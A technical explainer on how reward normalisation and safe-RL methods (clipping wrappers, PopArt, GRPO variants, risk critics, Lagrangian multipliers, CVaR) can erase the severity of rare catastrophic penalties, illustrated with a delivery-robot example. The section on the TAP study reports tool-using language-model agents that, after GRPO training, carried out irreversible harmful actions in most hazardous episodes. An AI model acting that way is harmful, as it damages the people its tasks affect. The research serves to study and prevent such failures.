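Many programs normalise rewards before the agent sees them. The wrapper VecNormalize, from a popular library of training programs, is a common choice. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, it performs these steps by default:

1. It updates a running discounted return, R ← 0.99·R + r, and the running variance of R.
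2. It divides the reward r by the standard deviation of R, without subtracting a mean.
3. It clips the result to between −10 and 10.

The third step discards part of a rare penalty. If the robot always takes the short route, a collision happens on about one step in 12,000. The standard deviation of R is then about 91, so a delivery becomes 0.011 and a collision becomes −110, which the wrapper clips to −10. The effective severity is 10/0.011, or about 910, and the short route again looks better than the safe one. The loss grows as collisions become rarer:

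| Steps per collision | Standard deviation of R | Effective severity | Penalty C needed for an effective severity of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 | 3,200 | 6,300 |
| 12,000 | 91 | 910 | 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.5 | 105 | 200,000 |

Unlike ordinary reward clipping, this wrapper responds to a larger C, because a larger penalty raises the standard deviation and so shrinks the scaled delivery rewards. But no fixed C is right throughout training, because the standard deviation gradually falls as the robot learns to avoid collisions, and the effective severity falls with it.

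Gymnasium's NormalizeReward wrapper performs the same division but doesn't clip, so it preserves the 10,000 to 1 ratio between rewards scaled at the same time. Its documentation warns that the scaling depends on past trajectories and will be wrong if the wrapper is new or the policy has recently changed.

Unlike PopArt, neither wrapper adjusts the critic when the scale changes. If the robot's first collision comes after 12,000 steps, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to 91. Every value the critic has learned is then about 28 times too large, and the critic has to relearn it.

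*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second safeguard for a categorical critic. It divides rewards by the standard deviation of returns or by the ratio of the highest return so far to the critic's highest bin, whichever is larger. Across 57 simulated control tasks, leaving out this scaling lowered the average score from 0.892 to 0.852. This supports the method for ordinary tasks, but the safeguard tracks only the highest return, so a collision never triggers it. The collision's return can then fall below the lowest bin and lose severity. Tracking the largest magnitude instead would prevent this, but one collision would then shrink the scaled reward for every later delivery, because the recorded maximum never decays.

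The same paper doesn't subtract a mean from the rewards, because shifting them can change the best policy when episodes end. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) trains a program to manage a power grid under wildfire risk, where line failures cause penalties far larger than the usual costs. Before computing advantages, it shifts and scales the rewards of each episode to a mean of zero and a variance of one, "regardless of how many failures occurred". One benefit is that the same settings worked on two grids of different sizes.

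This method would erase the severity of the robot's catastrophe. In a collision trip, eleven rewards of 1 and one of −9,999 become eleven of +0.30 and one of −3.32, and these numbers are the same for any large C. The twelve equal rewards of an ordinary trip all become zero. Without discounting, both trips have a return of zero. With γ = 0.99, the collision trip is worth +0.19 at the junction, because the negative reward comes last and discounting shrinks it most. The collision trip therefore looks better than the ordinary one.

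Within an episode, the action just before a failure still has a clearly bad outcome, so the method can discourage an immediate mistake. But it can't properly compare an episode full of failures with one that has none, which is the comparison the robot needs at the junction. The power-grid program uses the original rewards for evaluation, so lost severity could show up in evaluation if failures are common enough.

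### Ignoring outliers when measuring the scale

A program can avoid the jump in scale by measuring scale only from typical outcomes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. When updating the policy, DreamerV3 divides returns by max(1, S), where S is a smoothed estimate of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns.

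DreamerV3 scales returns using percentiles because a few unusual episodes could otherwise shrink all the other returns too much. The scaling is also meant to let one entropy weight, 0.0003, work for every task. A lower limit of 1 on the divisor prevents the agent from magnifying noise when rewards are rare, a problem the paper describes in methods that divide by a standard deviation close to zero. With fixed settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks.

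For the robot, S is 2, the distance between returns of 10 and 12. Only one trip in 2,000 has a collision, so collisions fall far outside the percentile range, and S stays at 2 whether C is 10,000 or a million. Differences between ordinary returns therefore don't shrink as C grows, and a collision keeps its full size relative to them. The drawback is that the noise from collisions also reaches the policy undiminished. When C is 10,000, the rare trip with a collision has an advantage of about −5,000.

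The behaviour changes abruptly if more than 5% of returns include a disaster, which could happen early in training. S then approaches C, and a difference of 2 shrinks to 0.0002 until the agent becomes safer. DreamerV3 also learns its policy entirely from imagined trips, so the penalty has an effect only if the learned model predicts collisions at roughly the right rate.

### Return-based scaling

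Schaul and colleagues divide the critic's temporal-difference errors, rather than its targets, by a scale based on all the data the agent has ever seen:

σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ)·E[G²]

Here γ counts as zero on the last step of an episode, so it varies even when the designer sets it to a constant. The formula approximates the variance of the errors early in training. Schaul and colleagues prefer it to measuring the errors directly, because the errors shrink as the critic improves. In a simple test, dividing by recent errors kept magnifying the remaining noise until the error suddenly jumped a thousandfold.

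If the robot always takes the short route, Var(r) is about 8,300, Var(γ) is 0.076 and E[G²] is about 99,900, so the scale is about 126. Dividing by this scale turns a collision's error of −10,000 into −79 and an ordinary error of 1 into 0.008. The learned values keep their full severity because the scale barely changes once the agent has seen many collisions. With plain SGD, this scaling is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 126.

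Schaul and colleagues stress that the first extreme reward must enter the statistics before the agent learns from it, which is difficult when many machines collect data in parallel. Their program therefore also computes a scale from the current batch and uses it if it is larger than the one from the statistics.

They compared their method with PopArt in Asterix, where the score counter's reset acts as a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's scale made large jumps and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling kept learning stable. This is the closest available test of PopArt on a rare, enormous penalty, but it is not entirely fair. The researchers used untuned settings with β = 0.001 and capped the scale at 1,000. Without the cap, Proposition 2 would have limited the normalised target's magnitude to about 32, which requires a scale above 30,000. With the cap, the target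 could reach about −1,000, which may have contributed to the collapses.

In the agent with ten value functions, PopArt did almost as well as return-based scaling across all 57 games, though its median score was much lower. Both methods prevent value functions with large rewards from outweighing the others, but neither changes the balance within a single value function, where a collision still dominates any batch that contains it.

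## What happens to a severe penalty when language models are trained by comparing answers in groups?

PopArt measures its scale over thousands of targets. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, measures a new scale for every prompt, often from a group of 4 to 32 answers. One severe penalty in such a small group largely determines the scale. GRPO then divides the penalty by that scale, so the penalty's size cancels out.

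### How GRPO scores an answer

PPO normally needs a critic about as large as the language model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, avoids that cost. For each prompt, the model writes G answers, and each answer receives a score r. The group's average score replaces the critic's prediction, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

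where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G scores. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, and the program then applies PPO's clipped update.

### Why the size of the penalty cancels

Suppose G − 1 answers score s and one catastrophic answer scores s − C. Then

r̄ = s − C/G

σ = C·√(G − 1)/G

The catastrophic answer lies C(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others lies C/G above it. Dividing by σ gives advantages of −√(G − 1) and +1/√(G − 1), and C has disappeared. For a group of eight:

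| Penalty C | σ | Catastrophic answer | Each other answer | A quality difference of 1 among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | −2.65 | +0.38 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 3,307 | −2.65 | +0.38 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 330,719 | −2.65 | +0.38 | 0.000003 |

In a group of eight answers, a larger penalty erases the differences between the other seven without pushing the catastrophic answer down any harder. The limit on that push rises slowly with group size, to 3.87 for 16 answers and 5.57 for 32.

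Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude, whatever the scores. They also tested the effect of an extreme score on 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers, without retraining a model. When they shifted one score by about 113 times the typical spread within a group, the other answers kept only 3.6% of their differences in advantage. Limiting how far any score could lie from the group's centre preserved 52%. Like reward clipping, this limit would also shrink an intended penalty.

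The division also enlarges trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, shows that one answer scoring slightly above seven equal ones gets the same advantage as a complete success among seven failures. The same holds for low scores, so an answer that is 0.01 worse than its neighbours gets −2.65, just like a catastrophe. (The paper's own figure is 2.47, because it uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger.)

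### The delivery robot in groups of eight

Suppose a language model plans the delivery robot's trips, and the program tries eight plans per trip in a simulator. Four take the safe route and four take the short one:

| Plan | Score | Advantage, group without a collision | Advantage, group with one collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 10 | −1 | +0.3777 |
| Short route, no collision | 12 | +1 | +0.3783 |
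| Short route, collision | −9,988 | – | −2.6458 |

With the single policy parameter from the section on noise, the gradient is +0.5, towards the short route, for a group without a collision and −0.19 for a group with one. Only about one group in 250 contains a collision, so the average gradient is about +0.497 and the model learns to prefer the short route.

The effective severity is about 11, and it stays at about 11 even if C is raised to a million. The average update would discourage the short route only if that route ended in a collision more than about one time in four.

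### When every answer is catastrophic

The advantage of a catastrophic answer also depends on how many others there are in the group:

| Catastrophic answers out of eight | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are equally catastrophic, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, however large the penalty. Because σ is also zero, programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.

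*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses the opposite case, in which every answer is correct, and considers adding artificial answers that score zero. By the same algebra, adding one artificial harmless answer to a group of eight catastrophic ones would give each catastrophic answer an advantage of −0.33, again for any C.

Groups can very often provide no training signal because all their answers get the same score. *DeLoop* (2026) trained a language model agent that tended to repeat the same action. When the reward required an exact match with a reference action, scores differed in only 2.7% of groups, and the agent still got stuck in loops in 52.7% of runs. Penalising each repeated action reduced this to 15.0%, whereas a single reward per episode left it at 47.3%. A penalty tied to the harmful step may therefore be more effective than one applied to the whole episode, although the experiment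 did not involve rare disasters.

### Normalising over a whole batch

PPO programs often normalise advantages too, but usually over an entire batch (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, batch scaling makes a group's influence proportional to its share of the variance in scores. A catastrophe on one prompt therefore outweighs a trivial flaw on another in the same batch.

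The penalty's size still cancels when updates are averaged across batches. Suppose the robot's program normalises actual returns over batches of 100 trips, half on each route. In the 95% of batches that have no collision, the gradient is +0.5, which favours the short route. In a batch with one collision, it is only −0.05, because the collision inflates the scale for all 100 trips. The average update disfavours the short route only when batches reach roughly 8,000 trips, with about four collisions per batch on average.

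### Dropping the division

Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by σ. They left out the division because it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, where nearly all answers get the same score. Murphy shows that the resulting advantage equals, up to a constant factor, each answer's score minus the average of the others.

In the robot example, this restores the severity. A group with one collision now has a gradient of about −624 instead of −0.19, and the average over all groups is −2, the correct value. But 249 groups in 250 still push the policy towards the short route, and the remaining one pushes it away about 1,250 times as hard. Clipping the gradient's norm would shrink that large update but discard the severity again. A group of eight equally catastrophic answers still gives no signal, because subtracting the mean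 reduces all eight scores to zero.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread amplifies noise in GRPO too. GRPO therefore scales down reward differences in groups that contain a catastrophe and amplifies chance differences in ordinary groups.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on maths problems with scores of 0 or 1, so their results provide little evidence about large penalties. DAPO, another variant, changes which groups contribute to an update (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), but it doesn't restore the size of a penalty within a group.

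### Normalising each reward separately

Designers often add several rewards together, such as one for usefulness and one for safety. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that when GRPO uses such a sum, the reward with the largest variance has the most influence on the advantage. They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With a Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one example the model stopped writing Japanese altogether.

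MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. In translation, it raised accuracy to 0.66 and readability to 0.69. A separate language model preferred its translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. In a simulated choice among 50 actions, MO-GRPO learned from three rewards whose noise differed by a factor of 100, while GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the less noisy rewards.

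Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying any one reward by a positive constant does not change how MO-GRPO ranks answers. If the robot's program normalised deliveries and collisions separately, training on a group with a collision would still favour the short route, because deliveries would contribute +0.5 to the gradient and the collision −0.19. The effective severity would be about 3 for any value of C.

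*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately and then normalises the total over the batch. Liu, Dong and colleagues were concerned that GRPO gives a pair of answers scoring 0 and 1 the same advantages as a pair scoring 0 and 2. Over five training runs on calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, but the experiment doesn't show that this difference caused the failure.

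A designer can restore severity by weighting the collision term after normalising it. In the robot example, the weight would have to exceed about 660 with groups of eight, or about 485 with groups of 16, so the right weight depends on group size as well as on the harm. GDPO's final step would largely undo such a weight, because it scales down the advantages in batches that contain a collision but not in others.

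Changing a reward's weight can also have less effect than expected. In a maths task, Liu, Dong and colleagues reduced the weight of a reward for short answers from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, and the share of overlong answers on one test changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, raising accuracy on that test from 53.1% to 57.7%. The equivalent rule for the robot would reward deliveries only on trips without a collision, which by itself amounts to a penalty of 12 for a collision.

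*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights during training, raising the weight on a violation while it happens too often. If the program combines rewards and violations before normalising, changing one weight changes the shared σ and so the influence of every other term. In a driving benchmark, normalising first kept the car within the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes, compared with 88.7% for combining first. In a small grid task with a 1% limit on violations, combining first instead drove violations almost to zero, although the learned weights were small.

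### Experiments with larger penalties

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, provide the most direct test of penalty size. They built 1,295 tasks in which an agent uses software tools to carry out harmless requests. In 12.4% of episodes on average, a hidden hazard turns the direct approach into an irreversible catastrophe. The agent can check first, but checking costs a little reward. They trained three models with GRPO in groups of 32, then repeated the training with every negative reward multiplied by 4 or 8. The table gives the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm:

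| Model | Before training | GRPO | Penalty × 4 | Penalty × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 95.9% |

Even with the penalty multiplied by eight, every model was more harmful after training than before. Dong and colleagues report that where harm fell, the agents were not checking more often. They partly blame the goal of maximising average reward, but a large enough penalty changes which policy has the highest average. On a task with the median hazard rate of 8% and the median penalty of 0.70, multiplying the penalty by eight adds about 0.39 to the expected penalty for acting directly, if doing so always triggers the hazard. Before the increase, acting directly was better than checking first by at most 0.30, so an agent that maximised expected reward on such a task would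 now check first.

The division by σ is a likely reason the agents didn't, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because Dong and colleagues didn't test a higher penalty without the division. Each result also comes from a single run of 40 training steps, and the untrained models avoided harm in only 8–21% of hazardous episodes, which left few good examples to learn from.

Their own method, TAP, gives exponentially more weight to the worst answers after normalising the scores. It reduced harm to 66.5%, 81.6% and 56.9% for the three models, below the untrained level in each case. TAP raises the limit on a catastrophic answer's advantage from √(G − 1) to G − 1, or from 5.57 to 31 in groups of 32. The limit still doesn't depend on C. For the robot's groups of eight, the effective severity would rise only from about 11 to 16.

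A larger safety weight had a much stronger effect in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which tested prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Many answers remained unsafe when the weight varied between 3 and 10 during training. With the weight fixed at 30, all answers met the safety threshold, but the model also heavily penalised borderline answers. The comparison changed both the size of the weight and whether it could vary, and the prompts made unsafe answers common, so it doesn't show what a larger penalty would do for a disaster that happens once in 1,000 answers.

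## Which methods keep the severity without destabilising training, and how can one check?

GRPO loses a penalty's size because it combines the penalty with ordinary rewards and then divides everything by one number. A program can avoid this by training one critic to predict ordinary rewards and another to predict how likely a catastrophe is. It then applies the penalty C only when it chooses an action or updates its policy.

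### Separate critics for reward and risk

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability of ending in a dangerous state, and show that a critic can learn it just as it learns a value. The program records a cost c of 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected sum of these costs is the probability of a catastrophe. The two critics have the targets

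y_r = r + γ·Q_r(s′, a′)

y_c = c + Q_c(s′, a′)

and the agent picks the action with the highest combined value:

Q_r(s, a) − C·Q_c(s, a)

The next action a′ in both targets is the one with the best combined value in s′. For the delivery robot, the critics should learn these values:

| Route | Reward critic | Risk critic | Combined, C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Short | 12 | 0.001 | 2 |

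The reward critic's targets lie between 0 and 12 and the risk critic's between 0 and 1, so neither is trained on a target of −9,999. Changing C does not require relearning either value for a given policy.

Geibel and Wysotzki give two reasons for not just using a large negative reward. The designer still wouldn't know how probable the disaster is, and it seems inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion that could kill people in a chemical plant's return. They prefer to set a limit on acceptable risk. Their algorithm maximises ξ·Q_r − Q_c, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ if both critics use the same discount factor. It starts with ξ at 0, where only safety counts, and raises ξ until the risk exceeds that limit.

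In a 6 × 6 grid where 21% of moves went astray, the algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, which equals a penalty of about 1.6 when the goal is worth 1. The robot would switch to the short route at ξ = 0.0005, the equivalent of the break-even penalty of 2,000. The algorithm would have to raise ξ in very small steps, because a first step of 0.01 would already lower the penalty to 100.

### What separation solves

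The main benefit is in the lower layers. In the earlier two-weight example, one collision moved the critic's prediction from 1 to +58.5, in the wrong direction. Suppose a risk critic of the same form has weights of 0.5 and 0.002, so it predicts 0.001. With the same learning rate, a collision raises the prediction to about 0.00125, a small step in the right direction.

The usual safeguards also become harmless. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 doesn't affect a cost of 0 or 1. No error exceeds 1, so the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 stays quadratic and the critic still learns the true average. In a batch of 32, one collision contributes about 0.03 to the gradient, well below a gradient-norm limit of 0.5.

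But collisions are just as rare with separate critics. If both critics use a table or a single linear layer and train with plain SGD at the same learning rate, their combined estimate is exactly what one critic would learn from the full penalty. One collision still shifts the combined value by 10, because it changes the risk estimate by 0.001 and the program multiplies that by 10,000. The values of similar states also shift by as much as before.

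Adam causes the same problem here because it ignores the overall scale of the gradients. Once the risk critic is accurate, the error is 0.001 on an ordinary trip and 0.999 on a collision. With one trip per update, Adam would again lose about half the severity, so the critic would learn a risk of about 0.0005. The short route would then appear to be worth 7, which is wrong but still below 10.

### Estimating a probability of 0.001

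The robot needs an accurate estimate of a very small probability. If the risk critic gives the safe route a catastrophe probability of 0.0008 instead of 0, that route's combined value falls to 2, the same as the short route's. An error of 0.01, which would be minor in most uses of a neural network, changes a route's value by 100 here. Even with separate critics, estimating the short route's risk to within 10% still takes 99,900 complete trips.

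*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent learning risk by temporal differences must repeatedly reach the error states, such as car collisions or helicopter crashes. Once the robot avoids the short route, its risk critic can lose what it learned about collisions, as any other critic can.

Having a separate risk critic does make the earlier remedies easier to apply. The program can train the risk critic alone with importance sampling, or with a separate memory of dangerous states like the fear model's. The risk critic could also learn from near misses, as in Cheng and Weare's work, but their guarantee would not apply if the critic is a neural network.

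### When the multiplier becomes the penalty

In an actor-critic method, the policy update uses a combined advantage. Bista writes it as

A = A_r − λ·A_c

where A_r and A_c are the advantages for reward and cost. The multiplier λ has the same role as C. If the robot takes each route half the time and both critics are accurate, the short route has a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +0.0005. With λ at 10,000, the combined advantage is −4, a perfectly ordinary number. If the program instead uses the actual outcome of each trip, a collision again has an advantage of −9,994. Accurate critics therefore keep the huge number out of the policy update, while raw outcomes bring it back.

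Many programs adjust λ during training instead of fixing it. The designer sets a limit d on the expected cost J_c, and after each batch the program computes

λ ← max(0, λ + K·(J_c − d))

This is a Lagrangian method, and Bista describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. Suppose the designer allows one collision in 10,000 trips. The robot takes the short route until λ passes 2,000, so the method has to recreate the huge penalty. With K = 0.01, this takes about 220 million updates, because the robot exceeds its limit by only 0.0009 collisions per trip. The same K worked in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), but the simulated robots in that test had cost limits of 50 to 200 per episode.

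The multiplier λ also tends to oscillate. When it is below 2,000, the best policy always takes the short route, so λ rises until it passes 2,000, where the best policy never takes that route and λ falls again. Stooke and colleagues reduced these swings by adding a term proportional to the current violation and another that responds when costs are rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises this method and reports less oscillation, but only in simulation.

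Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost because λ can change quickly. A single critic trained on the combined reward would have to relearn its values after every change. They also found that a large λ can change the policy's parameters too much in one update, so they divide the whole objective by 1 + λ:

∇ = (∇J_r − λ·∇J_c)/(1 + λ)

The weights on reward and cost then add up to 1, and their ratio stays the same. For an update that uses actual outcomes, the effect is:

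| Multiplier λ | Cost term of a collision | After division | Difference of two deliveries, after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | −0.99 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | −10,000 | −1.00 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −1.00 | 0.000002 |

The division preserves the severity but slows ordinary learning, as dividing every reward by 10,000 would. It also changes the balance between the divided terms and any left undivided. With an undivided entropy bonus of weight 0.01, the robot would take the short route 48% of the time at λ = 10,000, and still 47.5% at λ = 1,000,000. Dividing the bonus by 1 + λ as well would fix this. Stooke and colleagues used the division in all their experiments, including the baselines, so their results don't show how much it helped.

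They did test another form of scaling, which multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

β = ‖∇J_r‖/‖∇J_c‖

In a navigation task, multiplying all rewards by 0.1 or 10 barely changed training with this scaling but changed it greatly without it. For a robot that takes each route half the time, the exact gradients are 0.5 and 0.00025. Their ratio, β, is 2,000, which is also the break-even penalty. A multiplier of 1 would then make both routes equally good.

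This result fails when collisions are rare. About 95% of batches of 100 trips have no collision, so the cost gradient is close to zero and β is meaningless. In a batch with one collision, β is only about 100, because the program gives the cost gradient the same length as the reward gradient. The severity then cancels out almost as it does in GRPO.

### Alternatives to an unlimited multiplier

Girgis and colleagues make the weights add up to 1. Their program learns an unrestricted number z for the reward and for each constraint, and each weight is e^z divided by the sum of all the e^z values. Weighting collisions 10,000 times as heavily as deliveries requires the two z values to differ by only 9.2, so no multiplier has to grow into the thousands.

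Their driving benchmark also compares one combined score with separate constraints. PPO avoided at-fault collisions in 94.4% of real scenes when trained on a score that any such collision reduced to zero. PPO-Lagrangian, which normally has separate critics for reward and cost, avoided them in 98.6%. However, it scored lower for progress along the route (0.721, compared with 0.862 for PPO), so some of the improvement may come from driving less. Collisions were also far more common than one in 1,000, which makes them much easier to learn from.

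Another option is to cap the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains with fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the last value before the average return falls to 75% of the return with no penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 in five simulated tasks. None of these multipliers changes the robot's behaviour, so its cap would be 1,000, the largest value tried, and λ could never reach 2,000.

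A single multiplier also can't show which trips were dangerous, because it responds to the average violation. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) makes this point about limits that the program checks only at the end of a run. With such limits, the critic still has to carry the penalty back through every earlier step.

### Setting low values inside the critic

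Some methods avoid a huge penalty by directly setting how low certain values should be for the critic. Thomas and colleagues do this for simulated robots that can fall over. When a step ends in an unsafe state, they replace the critic's prediction of the next value with −c/(1 − γ). They calculate c from the bound in the section on penalty size and update it using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ten steps of warning, the replacement value is only about −10.6. The agent also trains on short sequences predicted by a learned model, which can include falls that haven't happened.

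A value this mild is enough only when outcomes are certain. The robot's collisions depend on chance, so a value of −10.6 after a collision would barely affect the short route's average.

Tao and colleagues extend the idea to agents that learn only from recorded data. Their method, FASP (feasibility-aware safe reinforcement learning with pessimism), has four main steps:

1. The program gives each recorded action a safety score, which is the largest discounted cost within the next H steps of the same trip.
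2. A generative network produces further examples, including some unlike anything in the data, and a classifier picks out the unsafe ones.
3. The cost critic learns to predict a cost above a set threshold for unsafe or unfamiliar actions.
4. The reward critic learns to keep its predictions for the same actions below the bound discussed earlier.

Across nine simulated tasks, FASP averaged a normalised reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.08, where any cost below 1 counts as safe. FISOR, the comparison method with the lowest average cost, had a reward of 0.48 and a cost of 0.25. Looking further ahead made the agent safer but less effective. In a task where a car drives in a circle, extending the warning from 1 step to 14 cut the cost from 2.40 to 0.02 and the reward from 1.03 to 0.67.

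The safety score is less suitable for a chance event. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95 and threshold of 0.5, a short trip that ends in a collision scores about 0.57 at the junction, so the program labels the choice of route unsafe. It labels the same choice safe on the other 999 trips. Each label therefore reflects how one trip happened to end rather than how risky the route was.

PARS, the method from Kim and colleagues that gives low values to physically impossible actions, does so by adding a second term to the critic's loss:

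α·(Q(s, a) − Q_min)²

Here Q_min is the lowest possible ordinary return, r_min/(1 − γ), multiplied by the same factor as the rewards. The low value is therefore never an outlier compared with ordinary returns. On eight maze tasks, PARS reached an average score of 81.6 after training on recorded data, while the best of the general-purpose methods reached 60.6. After further practice in the simulator, the scores were 95.2 and 78.4. Removing the penalty during this practice made learning unstable.

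These results show that a critic can learn deliberately low values without becoming unstable. But PARS penalises imaginary actions and involves no accidents. The costs in FASP's tasks are small and repeated, such as 1 for each contact with a boundary. The falls in the experiments by Thomas and colleagues are closest to real catastrophes because they end the episode, but the penalties are modest and the falls are largely predictable. None of the three methods has been tested on a disaster that happens once in 1,000 trips and carries a penalty in the thousands.

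### Critics that learn the whole distribution

A critic can also learn how likely each possible return is, as the categorical critic with unevenly spaced bins does. Another type learns quantiles, the returns below which given shares of outcomes fall, and averages them to estimate the value. It can miss a rare disaster entirely:

| Number of quantiles | Lowest share represented | Learned value of the short route |
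|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25% | 12 |
| 600 | 0.083% | −4.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 2 |

These figures assume evenly spaced quantiles and perfect training. With 200 quantiles, collisions are too rare to affect even the lowest one. With 600, one quantile represents the collision but counts for 1/600 of the average instead of 1/1,000, so the critic overestimates the expected penalty.

An agent that has learned the distribution of returns can give extra weight to bad outcomes. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst few percent of returns. The worst 5% of short trips have an average return of −188, because collisions are 20 times as common among them. With CVaR, the break-even penalty falls from 2,000 to 100, so a much smaller C would keep the robot on the safe route. But the agent still has to see collisions. After 1,000 short trips, there is a 37% chance that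 it has seen none, in which case the worst 5% look like the rest.

*Saute RL* (2022) gives some evidence about rare bad outcomes, although it doesn't test distributional critics as such. It compares safety costs during training in Car Goal, a simulated navigation task:

| Method | Average cost | 90% of episodes cost at most | 99% of episodes cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
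| Stooke and colleagues' controller | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-based method | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The CVaR-based method had zero cost in at least nine episodes out of ten, yet its worst 1% of episodes had costs of 39 or more. Sauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, did better with little loss of reward. Even so, an event that happens once in 1,000 episodes would not show up in the 99th percentile.

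### Checking the severity

A designer can check any of these methods, and the ordinary single critic, with the same procedure:

1. Log one delivery and one collision after every transformation, including reward wrappers, normalisers, targets, losses and advantages.
2. Divide the collision's value by the delivery's at each stage to convert it back to original units.
3. Calculate the effective severity of the learned value or average update, and compare it with the break-even penalty.
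4. Store a set of states from just before collisions, keep them out of training, and record the critic's predictions for them throughout.
5. Multiply C by ten, train again, and see whether the values and behaviour change.

With the clipping reward wrapper from the section on PopArt, the first two steps would show that a collision is still worth 10,000 deliveries after the division but only 910 after the clipping, so the designer would know to change the clipping.

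Some problems don't show up in a log of single rewards. A squashed value scale, for example, loses severity only when the critic averages many numbers, so the third step has to use realistic proportions. The designer can feed the program made-up data with 999 ordinary short trips for every collision and check that the average update makes the short route less likely. The effective severity of a learned value V is again (12 − V)/0.001. With separate critics, it is C times the estimated risk, divided by 0.001.

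Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated drivers with PPO-Lagrangian and added a danger score from an image-recognition model to the multiplier's update. They then replayed the logged updates from 189 runs without the added term. The multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run, so the term had almost no effect. It never exceeded 0.005 in size, while the difference between the measured cost and its limit had a median of 15.2. A designer could check the effect of a catastrophe penalty in the same way, by replaying updates without it.

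The designer needs to know the correct value of each stored state. The state just before a chance collision is worth about −9 rather than −9,999, because most visits to it end well. If the prediction drifts from −9 back towards 1, the critic is forgetting the penalty. Predictions for similar but safe states should stay near their ordinary values, and a sudden drop suggests that the penalty is spilling over to them. It also helps to include states from many steps before a collision and to record the policy's probability of a dangerous action, which kept rising again in the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues.

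The last test gives a clear signature for each kind of distortion. The learned value of the short route should be:

| Training method | C = 10,000 | C = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion, or accurate separate critics | 2 | −88 |
| Rewards clipped to ±1 | 11.999 | 11.999 |
| Square-root scale, ε = 0.01 | 10.68 | 4.58 |
| Symmetric logarithm | 11.85 | 11.82 |

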